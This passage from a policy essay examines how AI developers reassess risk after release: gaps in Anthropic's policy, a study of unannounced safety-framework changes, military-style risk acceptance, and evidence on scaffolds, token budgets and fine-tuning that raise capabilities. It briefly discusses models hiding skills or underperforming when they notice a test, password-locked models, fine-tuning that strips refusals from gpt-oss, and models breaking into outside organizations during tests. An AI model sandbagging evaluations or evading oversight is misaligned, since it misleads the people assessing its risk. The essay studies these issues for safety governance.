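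The two executives also approve a single Risk Report on all covered models as of one date, so a later reviewer may find it hard to tell which version of which model, with which tools, the approval covered. A program following Gill's reading of the military policy would instead accept each hazard for a specified configuration.

The most significant gap is that the policy doesn't provide for a model to lose its approval if the next report is late, or if reviewers reject the reasoning in the last one. METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. Under the policy, that conclusion had no automatic effect on the models. Anthropic must obtain an outside review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and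 omits information that an outside researcher would need, or when the Trust asks for one.

The European code leaves a similar gap. A signatory explains to the AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable, but it can sell the model without waiting for the office to agree. In both systems, an out-of-date acceptance stays in effect until someone chooses to end it.

### Revisions that developers do not clearly announce

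A developer can change a reassessment schedule by revising the document that contains it. Zhu's September 2026 study of silent revisions measured how easily outsiders can detect changes to such documents.

Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and whatever each developer published to explain its revisions. Seven developers had at least two versions. Zhu compared 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions, including commitments that appeared only in the later version. A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a result. For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the developer's explanation would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

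Developers did not announce 64 percent of the material changes. That figure covers 392 material changes across the eight pairs for which the developer had published some explanation. It includes many changes for which the developer named the general area but gave no details. If those count as announced, the unannounced share falls to 30 percent. Zhu excluded four revisions by xAI from both figures because the company had explained none of them.

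Of the changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened, removed or relocated one, and developers were also less open about these changes. They did not clearly announce 70 percent of weakened commitments, compared with 52 percent of strengthened ones. Zhu does not conclude that developers meant to hide the changes, since the people who write the announcements may just be keen to describe what they have added.

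Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite was the largest revision in the study, with 86 material changes. Readers of the company's explanation could not clearly identify 58 of them, and 27 went unmentioned. Anthropic usually publishes a marked-up copy showing every edit, but did not for this revision. Zhu's examples of unmentioned changes include a dropped promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The fourfold compute trigger is not among the examples in the study's main text. Anthropic's changelog omits the trigger's removal and describes the new version only as a "comprehensive rewrite", with a link to a separate explanation. In the October 2024 entry, by contrast, Anthropic described the change from three months to six and gave the reason.

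The figures deserve some caution because only Claude models were used to check their reliability. The checks used further runs of the model that made the first pass, and two other models. Those two often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was fully or partly announced, and their agreement fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The 64 percent depends on that distinction, and on a sample of the same changes the two models' figures were three to six points lower than Zhu's. They agreed with Zhu far more often about which changes went wholly unmentioned, so the 30 percent is more reliable. Anthropic makes all of these models and is one of the companies studied. Nothing in the results suggests that this skewed them, but a check by human readers would help.

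Unannounced policy changes undermine scheduled reassessment. As Zhu points out, an auditor who compares a company's conduct with its current policy accepts each change as the new baseline. A military program avoids this problem because it must keep the record behind each acceptance.

Changing a risk threshold makes successive reports harder to compare, even when the change is announced. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again on July 8, a week before the August report's coverage date. The July version clarified that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic disclosed both changes and covered the new threshold in the August report, but readers who want to know whether the risk rose between February and August still have to work out how much of any difference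 comes from the new definition.

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it made the commitment stronger or weaker. Publishing a marked-up copy would provide most of this information with almost no effort. California already requires large developers to justify material modifications within 30 days, and the European code requires a changelog that explains how and why a framework changed, but neither requires an itemized list.

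### The reply to these objections

Supporters of scheduled reassessment can accept most of this and point out that the realistic alternative is often no reassessment at all. Without a schedule, an estimate that was wrong at release can stand for as long as people use the model, which is much worse than a seven-month delay.

The first two Risk Reports offer some support for scheduled reassessment. In August, Anthropic raised the estimate of catastrophic harm it had published in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A company that has to return to a subject twice a year may reach a conclusion it would rather avoid. In the August report, Anthropic also disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its filters against help with biological weapons. The policy requires such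 disclosures, and outsiders might otherwise never have learned of the lapse. But eleven months is nearly twice the longest gap allowed between reports, so the schedule evidently did not end the lapse quickly.

Published reports also let outsiders dispute a developer's reasoning. METR could identify the weak points in the February report because Anthropic had set out its reasoning there. METR's doubts about the July models became public five days before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, though the review may not have caused the announcement, since Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Criticism tends to come late. METR published its review of the August report 83 days after the report came out, nearly halfway to the deadline for the next one.

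These are good reasons to have a schedule as a backstop, but weaker reasons to rely on one. Fast changes need an evidence trigger, and the European code's is considerably better than Anthropic's because it covers new knowledge about an unaltered model. Neither system sets a consequence for a missed date. A developer could combine the code's triggers with Anthropic's published reports and add a rule that automatically narrows access to a model if nobody has renewed the acceptance by the deadline. Staff would then need a signature to keep the model fully available, whereas now they need a decision to restrict it. The rule would work only for models on the developer's own servers.

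## The case for accepting risk per application rather than per model

Anthropic's two executives approve each Risk Report for all the models it covers, whatever customers use those models for. According to a fourth view, an official can accept risk only for a system with a stated use, because only such a system has a baseline for normal operation. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, so nobody can describe its normal operation or recognize a departure from it.

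This view is also a reconstruction. It draws mainly on two papers that mention MIL-STD-882, but neither discusses accepting a risk again after a model changes.

### What a general-purpose model lacks

In MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense defines a system as an organized set of equipment, software, data, people and other resources that carry out "a designated function within a stated environment with specified results". The table compares a language model that anyone can rent with a hypothetical tool that uses it. The tool reads a mechanic's description of a helicopter fault and lists the inspections needed before the helicopter flies again.

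| Part of the definition | General-purpose model | Helicopter tool |
|---|---|---|
| Software and data | Weights, system prompt, safeguards | The same, plus the repair manuals |
| Personnel | Anyone with an account | 40 mechanics, and inspectors who check their work |
| Designated function | None beyond answering requests | List the inspections a fault requires |
| Stated environment | Wherever a customer connects it | Two repair depots |
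| Specified results | None | Every inspection in the manual for that fault |

The model lacks the three things analysts need most to rate a risk. Severity depends on what the answer is for. A line missing from a poem does no harm, but one missing from an inspection list could kill a crew. Probability requires some count of exposure, and a general-purpose model has no natural unit to count, because a poem and an inspection list are each one request. The standard also has analysts look for hazards in the "intended use or application and operational environment", and it describes software as "generally application-specific".

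### Khlaaf's operational domain

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) borrows a remedy from automated driving, where engineers specify an operational design domain, the conditions a car is designed to work in. A car that drives safely on highways in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm.

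Khlaaf wants assessors to define such a domain for other AI systems too, including general-purpose models, before they assess the risk. Without one, she argues, the number of possible applications makes the assessment "intractable". She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. A general-purpose model therefore needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

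Her domain has five categories:

- the application, such as health or finance
- the people involved, from users to the workers who label training data
- the "vector", the part of the system through which harm can arise, such as training data, source code or an interface
- protected characteristics, such as race or disability
- assets, such as data, money and equipment

Assessors choose an application and go through every category, even those that don't look risky, to find hazards that arise when the categories interact. They rate each hazard, choose mitigations, and rate it again until no undesirable risk remains. In one of her examples, developers train a skin cancer classifier on too few images of darker skin. The application is health, the vector is training data, the protected characteristic is race, and the likely result is missed cancers. She rates the hazard 2B, which would be High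 in the military table.

Khlaaf recommends MIL-STD-882E as a basis for AI risk frameworks because it deals with whole systems. Hardware safety techniques count random part failures, whereas software fails because of design flaws. She uses the standard's risk codes but doesn't discuss who should accept the risk. She also leaves open how to estimate probabilities, since a model's developer designs "how it learns, not what it learns". Defining the domain narrows the question, but assessors still have to estimate a probability.

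### The argument about military thresholds

In a later paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies have replaced the established terms of safety engineering with vaguer ones. They call this "safety revisionism" and say it lowers the standard military AI has to meet. They wrote the paper at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

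They distinguish risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society will bear, from a risk threshold, the level above which somebody must act. Following Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis, they hold that technologists in a democracy should measure risks and leave public decision-makers to judge how much is tolerable. They argue that AI companies now both measure the risks and judge how much is tolerable. The military standard separates these jobs in a similar way by having analysts rate a risk and an official accept it.

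Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the safety of AI systems "cannot be effectively evaluated in the abstract". A good score on puzzles or general tasks does not show that a model is fit to help choose targets or gather intelligence. They cite MIL-STD-882, among other sources, for the claim that nobody can show a defense system is safe without requirements specific to its application.

In a footnote, they also write that the standard defines "thresholds for acceptable risk". This somewhat overstates what the standard does, since it defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation", and a sufficiently senior official may accept even a High risk. The standard therefore supports their demand for a stated use better than their demand for limits set by democratic debate.

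Fixed limits would also need a stated use. One example is the safety integrity level, an engineering measure of how reliably a safety function works. At the strictest level, the function may fail between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of the times it is needed. An engineer can't apply that limit without knowing what the function is and when it is needed.

### Who accepts the risk after a change

If risk can be accepted only for a defined system, then putting a scaffold or a fine-tuned version to use creates a new system, and whoever does so has to obtain a new acceptance. A firm that runs a published scaffold on its own computers would be creating a system, but publishing the scaffold would not create one, because a scaffold on a website has no users or environment yet.

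Accepting risk per application would help with some of the changes that the developer in the earlier software-repair example noticed late or could not control. An outsider published a scaffold in March, and the developer did not find it until April. A firm that wanted to use it would have known at once, because its own staff had to install it, and they could have assessed the risk before switching it on. The firm would also know what the scaffold could reach, such as a test machine or a hospital's records. The rule would cover even an ordinary fine-tuning run, because it sets no minimum size for a change, unlike the European Commission's one-third test for modified models.

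Accepting risk per application works much less well when someone discovers something new about a model. When a researcher in the same example published a prompt that got the model past login screens, every firm using the model would have needed to hear about it and reassess its own system. That could mean thousands of assessments of one discovery, and firms that missed the news would not reassess at all.

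### A supplier updates a hosted model

Suppose the helicopter tool sends its questions to a model on a commercial supplier's servers. The military program that runs the tool must cover the model in its hazard analysis, as it would any commercial software, and must pass applicable requirements down to its suppliers. An optional task specifies what this includes, such as hazard analyses and test data. A supplier with thousands of other customers may refuse to provide them.

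In January, the program tests the tool on 2,000 old fault reports for which it knows the right answers. The tool omits a required inspection in four of them, or 0.2 percent. Human inspectors catch 95 percent of omissions, and the analysts estimate that one in 1,000 of the rest would cause a fatal crash. The probability of a fatal crash per fault report is:

0.002 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 1 in 10 million

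That is Improbable under the standard's example ranges, so the risk is Medium and the program manager accepts it.

The software needs its own rating. Because the tool only advises, it probably counts as "Influential". If an accident could be fatal, the program must analyze the requirements and architecture of such software as well as test it. The program cannot analyze the architecture of a model whose design the supplier keeps secret. Unless the supplier does that analysis, the program has to record the software's contribution to the risk as Medium, and the program manager's acceptance must cover that contribution too.

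In May, the supplier replaces the model but keeps its name. The new version does better overall in the supplier's tests. Three weeks later, a mechanic mentions that the lists look shorter, and the program's staff repeat their test. The new version omits an inspection in 30 of the 2,000 reports, or 1.5 percent, because it tends to condense long lists.

The extra omissions alone would raise the probability to 7.5 in 10 million, which is still Improbable. But the new version also explains its lists more persuasively, and inspectors catch only 80 percent of the omissions that staff plant to test them.

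0.015 × 0.20 × 0.001 = 3 in 1 million

The probability is now Remote and the risk is Serious, so accepting it requires a program executive officer's approval and the user representative's formal concurrence.

The supplier could not have found this problem by testing the model alone, because it depends on one depot's manuals and inspectors. This is the strongest argument for assessing applications. The example also shows that an application's owner can go weeks without noticing a change. Under paragraph 4.3.8, the new signature becomes due when the staff determine that the risk level has risen. Under Gill's stricter reading, the January acceptance stopped applying on the day of the update, and the mechanics used the tool for three weeks without a valid acceptance.

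### What version pinning fixes

A customer can often avoid such surprises through version pinning, which means requesting one exact version of a model instead of a name that always points to the latest. If the program had pinned the January version, the May update would not have reached the tool. Staff could have tested the new version separately and obtained any signature they needed before switching. Pinning turns a supplier's update into an ordinary engineering change, with a proposal to review.

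The supplier will eventually retire the January version, though, and the program will then have to move to a newer one even if its analysts haven't finished. A contract can require several months' notice or longer support, if the supplier agrees.

Pinning a version may also fix only the model's weights. The supplier could still change the classifier that screens requests, and a stricter classifier might refuse questions about the helicopter's flares because they contain explosives. The program should therefore repeat its test regularly even when the version number stays the same. The standard's guidance on software lists input and output testing for commercial products, which a customer can do without seeing inside the model.

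Pinning also does not stop changes in what people know about the model or how they use it. If a researcher finds a prompt that makes the January version ignore its instructions, the pinned copy remains vulnerable even after the supplier fixes the newer version. Inspectors may also grow careless as they get used to a tool that is usually right. The program could avoid retirement and hidden updates by running a copy on its own servers, if the supplier allows it, but it would then have to maintain the safeguards itself.

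### A stated use still needs enforcement

Experience with automated driving suggests that defining a system's operating domain is easier than keeping the system within it. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) point out that safety engineers have often relied on a human operator to stay within a system's limits, as when a pilot avoids extreme weather. A driverless car has to enforce its own limits. It must refuse some trips and respond safely if heavy rain arrives despite a sunny forecast.

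Koopman and Widen describe a series of collisions with emergency vehicles that involved at least 14 crashes, 15 injuries and one death. The recall that followed was for poor enforcement of the operating domain and driver attention, rather than for a single reproducible defect in the car's behavior. Koopman and Widen would remove the phrase "in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case, so that developers must also argue that a vehicle is acceptably safe in conditions they did not plan for.

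The paper is about vehicles, but the same problem affects software that uses a language model. The helicopter tool enforces its stated use fairly well if mechanics can enter only a fault code and a short description, but with an open text box they can ask it for anything the underlying model will answer.

### Hazards that follow the model

Some hazards depend very little on the application. A model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent can do so inside a homework tutor or a shopping assistant, unless the product blocks the request. The tutor's owner is unlikely to list nerve agents among the product's hazards, and an attacker can look for the product with the weakest controls.

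Even careful owners can each accept a small risk without anyone accepting the total. Suppose that the standard covers deliberate harm and that 10,000 applications use one model, each with a one-in-2-million chance per year of helping somebody commit a fatal attack. Each owner rates the hazard as Improbable, so the risk is Medium and a program manager's counterpart can accept it. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one such attack is about one in 200 per year. If a single system had that probability, the hazard would be rated Occasional and the risk High, so the most senior official would decide whether to accept it.

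The chances would probably not be independent, because one new prompt might work on many products at once. That would make separate assessments even less informative. In *Managing Inherent Risk*, a paper on air defense, Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026) distinguish the risk of a specific harmful event from the aggregated risk of one or more systems over a wider area and a longer time. They argue that engineers need to consider aggregated risk when they cannot foresee every event.

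Khlaaf and Myers West reply that misuse is an old problem, familiar from nuclear proliferation and cybercrime, and that general tests of dangerous capabilities don't identify hazards in a particular context. They also call many claims about such capabilities speculative. That criticism is harder to sustain for cyberattacks now that Anthropic has found that its models broke into outside organizations during tests. The comparison with proliferation also gives their argument little support, because governments try to prevent proliferation largely by controlling nuclear material at its source, and the nearest equivalent for AI is a decision about the model. Khlaaf and Myers West do accept that applying systematic safety methods to capability tests "can provide constructive outcomes".

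Accepting risk per application is also difficult because most people who change a model's effective capability run no safety program. A hobbyist who writes a scaffold has no acceptance authority, a small company may not have 2,000 fault reports with known answers, and a criminal won't assess the risk to his victims. A law could require ordinary businesses to assess their own systems, but it would still miss the people most likely to use a model for an attack.

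### An acceptance at each level

Aviation regulators certify engines in their own right and also certify the aircraft that use them, so Khlaaf's comparison is compatible with accepting risk both per model and per application. An engine comes with stated operating limits. A developer could similarly define its service as a system that answers registered customers' requests, with specified safeguards, and gives no significant help with a short list of catastrophic acts.

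The domain would still be very broad, and Khlaaf's method of going through every category for every application would be impractical. But for a few hazards, the developer doesn't need to list the applications. If strong tests show that the model cannot give useful help with a nerve agent, no product that uses it unmodified is likely to give that help either. Most other hazards, such as a missing inspection, depend on how the model is used, and only the application's owner can rate them.

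| | Acceptance for the model | Acceptance for the application |
|---|---|---|
| Typical hazard | Help with weapons or cyberattacks | A missing inspection |
| Who accepts | The developer's senior managers | The official responsible for the application |
| Main evidence | Tests with strong scaffolds and prompts | Tests on the application's own cases, with its users |
| What reopens it | A new version, better elicitation, wider access | A new model version, new users, a new use |

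Accepting risk both per model and per application makes sense because the hazards differ, and because only the developer's acceptance covers people who run no safety program. That acceptance would have to allow for fine-tuning and for scaffolds that the developer's customers might add.

The main danger is that each party relies on a control it wrongly believes the other is running. The helicopter program might count on the supplier's classifier to block dangerous requests, while the supplier relaxes the classifier for military customers because it assumes they vet their users. According to the standard's guidance, ownership of the whole "can become difficult to determine" when several organizations' systems work together. Each party should therefore list in its risk acceptance the controls it expects the other to maintain, and the acceptance should lapse if any of them stops. The supplier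 would then have to warn the program before relaxing the classifier, and the program would need a new signature before its mechanics used the tool again.

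## How far capabilities move after release

The four views rest on different guesses about how much a released model will change. If the gains are small, or grow at a rate a developer can forecast, a safety margin at release or a test every few months is enough. If a model can improve a great deal in a week, the margin would have to be very wide, and the next scheduled test would come too late. Researchers have measured many of these gains, mostly on tests of programming, puzzles and hacking, but they have usually compared two setups at about the same time and rarely followed one model for months.

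A test score can rise for three reasons. The model's effective capability may increase, as when a scaffold lets it finish work it could not finish before. Its behavior may change, as when fine-tuning stops it from refusing questions it could already answer. Or the measurement may change, as when testers fix a faulty task and the same model scores higher in the same setup. In the military rule's terms, the first two are changes to the system, and the third is new knowledge about an unchanged system.

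### An estimate from 2023

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to express all such gains in one unit. They reviewed techniques for improving a finished model, such as teaching it to use a web browser, putting worked examples in the prompt, or picking the best of many answers. For each technique, they asked how much more training computation a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without the technique. If a model without the technique needs five times the training computation to match the score of a model with it, the technique has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 5.

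Most of the techniques improved performance as much as training with more than 5 times the compute would have, and some matched more than 20 times. Fine-tuning a small model to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools matched more than 20 times the training compute on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, and it took about 0.1 percent of the compute used in the original training. Having a second model rate 100 candidate solutions and submit the best matched more than 26 times the training compute on a math test, although each answer then took about 200 times as much compute to produce. By comparison, Anthropic's 2025 trigger was a fourfold rise in effective compute.

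Davidson and colleagues took their results from other people's papers instead of running experiments, and they had little confidence in any single number. They also did not know how much a model would gain from several techniques combined. A technique's gain depends on the task, so a calculator might help a model with sums as much as 20 times the training would, but not help it with essays.

The estimate is also out of date. Before release, developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools, so users can't get those gains again afterward. Nobody appears to have repeated the estimate in the same unit. Later researchers have mostly reported gains in points on a test or in the length of tasks a model can finish.

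### One model on two harnesses

The largest recent gap between two setups comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules players must work out. People can solve all of them. A model's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with human players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's flagship model scored 62.7 percent on one harness and 99.9 percent on another, with the same weights.

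ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses two features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which keep the model's private reasoning between moves and summarize a long history instead of dropping it. The two headline scores come from different reasoning-effort settings, so a fair comparison has to match those settings.

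| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Even the smallest gap, 36 points, is larger than the 25-point margin that the cautious signer used in the earlier example. The Provider Adapter runs were cheaper at every level of effort, so extra spending does not explain the gap.

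OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away the model's reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long, so the model had to work out each game again every turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize ran both harnesses itself for GPT-6 Astra and found a bigger gap.

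Whether the higher score reflects a change in ability or in measurement depends on the user. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, already used both settings, so for their users the score corrects an estimate that was too low. For a firm whose own software discarded the reasoning, switching the settings on would make the model much more capable. An official who had accepted the risk of that firm's configuration would then be dealing with a changed system, while one who had accepted the risk of ChatGPT would have relied on a test that underestimated its abilities.

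The result should worry anyone who relies on a generic harness to approve a model. It is weaker evidence of how much a model improves after a careful developer releases it, because that developer would have tested the model with its own settings. ARC Prize also cautions that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

### Scaffolds that added little

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. People have doubted METR's figures because it uses its own general-purpose scaffolds instead of the commercial ones that AI companies have put a lot of work into. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this complaint on two models. Claude Opus 4.5 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code and in a simple loop called ReAct. GPT-5 ran in Codex and in Triframe, a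 METR scaffold in which copies of the model propose several next actions and other copies rate them.

The researcher resampled the results many times and recomputed the time horizons to check whether the differences could be due to chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples. Codex, a commercial tool, beat Triframe in only 14.5 percent, so it probably did slightly worse, but neither difference was statistically significant. Claude Code seemed like it might need a bigger budget, so the researcher raised its limit from 8 million tokens to 32 million, but the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

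The commercial tools may not have pulled ahead because companies built them for people who check in on the work, and METR's tasks have no such person. In the transcripts, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its own to-do list to the end after the plan had turned out badly, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes offered further help to a user who did not exist. METR's versions of the tools were also a little rough, and the researcher thought small fixes might improve them moderately. The researcher doubted that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex would more than double the time horizon, but an official would still want to know about a smaller gain.

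*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two scaffolds on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Under the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in a plain scaffold called Terminus-2. Most of that gap closed when the researchers extended the limits to 32 times the standard, because Codex had mainly made the models faster. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

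Whether a gain in speed is dangerous depends on the hazard. An attacker inside a monitored network may have minutes before somebody notices, so a faster scaffold helps. Speed matters much less to someone who can leave a model searching published code for flaws over a weekend.

A reasonable reading of these results is that a scaffold helps most when it removes a specific obstacle, such as lost memory or too little time, and that swapping one competent scaffold for another changes little once a model has tools, a record of its own work and enough time. That is fairly good news for a developer who wants to set a margin at release, because its testers can capture most of the gain with a decent scaffold. But this reading rests on a handful of models, and testers may not notice an obstacle they need to remove. OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score until its staff looked at the harness.

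### What a larger budget buys

The best-documented gains come from letting a model work for longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and a company called Irregular ran private hacking exercises with much larger token budgets than testers normally allow. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. At the higher limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

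AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. In its illustration, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each adds some 5.4 points. If the pattern held, the model would reach 35 percent at 100 million tokens and 53 percent at a billion, crossing a 50 percent threshold without any change to its weights, scaffold or prompts. A billion-token run might cost up to $1,200 if costs rose in proportion.

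Larger token budgets also lengthen time horizons considerably. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts the horizon of leading models on hacking tasks, at an 80 percent success rate, at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is somewhat doubtful because the longest task in the same set takes a person 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI also warned there that without the 2.5-million-token limit, the models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. A cautious reader would conclude only that the horizon grew several times over.

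Larger token budgets also improve performance on longer attacks. *The Last Ones*, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on that network and on a simulated industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of leveling off, and the person running the model needed no particular technical skill.

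Other subjects respond very differently. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public tests with the same simple scaffold. Each model attempted every task ten times. The scaffold summarized long histories and let the model submit answers repeatedly. In half the attempts, it also told the model whether each answer was right. The study compared scores at the budget testers typically use with scores at a much larger one.

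| Test | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (computer tasks) | 86 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 100 | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced math) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
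| HealthBench (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains behind the two large averages varied widely between models, and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks. The gains on the programming tests were small partly because the researchers measured them from the budgets testers already allow there, which run to millions of tokens. AISI's summary reports a rise of about 25 percent on the two programming tests when the budget goes from 1 million tokens to 10 million. A developer that had cleared its model at 1 million tokens would have seen a considerable gain later, but almost none if it had cleared the model at 7 million.

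HealthBench is the real exception, because the models stopped improving within the usual small budget. AISI thinks more compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program. McFadyen and colleagues found direct evidence for this on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points when it wasn't. Even the smaller gain is overstated, because the researchers counted a success if any submission was right, while a real user would have to know which one to believe.

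Hackers get this feedback automatically and would-be poisoners mostly do not, so the same larger budget may raise the risk of hacking a lot and the risk of poisoning very little. This is a reason to forecast gains separately for each hazard.

More computing can also fail to help, or even make results worse. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that performance leveled off in longer runs, while parallel attempts helped less than they might have because the models were bad at recognizing which attempt had succeeded. For software that operates websites, *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports that considering eight times as many options lowered the success rate on one test from 83.3 to 80.6 percent. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), four systems kept improving on four tests from 100,000 tokens to 100 million, but with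 diminishing returns. Late in a long run, starting over improved results more than continuing.

Accepting future improvement at release is easiest to justify for these gains. They can be very large, but in hacking they are smooth, and a developer can measure much of the curve before it releases anything. The developer then has to judge what budget an attacker could afford by the end of the period, allowing for falling prices.

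Forecasts based on older models can be far too low. AISI and McFadyen et al. both found that newer models gain more from extra computing than older ones. According to AISI, before November 2025 extra computing rarely changed the results on hacking tasks, because models lost track of what they were doing. A developer that had based its margin on the models of early 2025 would have forecast almost no gain, just before the gain became large.

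### Recovering ability that a model does not show

Every margin starts from a measurement, so it matters whether testers can find skills that a model has but does not display. This is hard to study because nobody normally knows what the hidden skills are. For *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Roger, 2024), researchers created hidden skills by training models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password.

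Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover all of the hidden capability. It sometimes also recovered skills that the demonstrations did not cover, including ones locked behind a different password. This suggests that a developer that fine-tunes its model on the dangerous task before release will find most of what the model can do, while one that only tries different prompts may miss a good deal that others could discover later.

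The method needs someone who can demonstrate the task well. Roger warns that it may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing the demonstrations. In 2024 this was mostly a concern about future models, but leading models now solve hacking exercises and math problems that most specialists cannot. The experiment also used models that people had trained to hide a skill in a known way, so it is not strong evidence about a model that does worse because it has noticed the test, as Anthropic has admitted its models might.

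### Fine-tuning an open-weight model to be dangerous

OpenAI ran the most thorough public test of what fine-tuning can add. Before it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They fine-tuned the model with OpenAI's best training methods and tested it before and after (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

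The biology scores rose substantially. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, and the fine-tuned version did better than the human experts. Most of that jump came from ending the refusals, because the model already had the knowledge. Further training had stopped the refusals with little loss of general ability. Wallace and colleagues credit most of the overall improvement in biology to the end of refusals and the use of a web browser. The fine-tuned model still did worse than the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, although the researchers had specifically targeted that skill.

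The gains in hacking were small. The score on professional-level exercises rose slightly, possibly by chance. On five simulated networks, every model the researchers tested failed every time unless they gave it hints. The released gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing rarely helped. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools or giving up too early. Other ways of improving the model added at most four points. The researchers estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve three quarters of the professional-level ones.

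OpenAI compared a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss with o3, another of its models, which it had rated below its High capability threshold. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests, trailed it on the others, and scored below it on hacking. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High in biology or hacking, even after fine-tuning.

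OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had a motive to find that the gains were small. But its staff used methods that few attackers could match, and they acknowledged that they might have fallen short because they had little specialist training data and used simple scaffolds. A bigger concern is that the result may not hold for newer models. Training on hacking exercises in 2025 did not fix the model's general clumsiness, but models have since become more competent at long tasks. A developer that cites this study to justify publishing a much stronger model in 2026 would be relying on it too heavily.

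The study shows why an official should distinguish a model's ability from its behavior when reading a test. If the January file records that the model "scores 0 on questions about biological threats", the score reflects refusals, which anyone with the weights can train away with very little computation. If the file records that the model fails to find mistakes in laboratory procedures even after training aimed at that skill, the finding is much more likely to remain true for a while.

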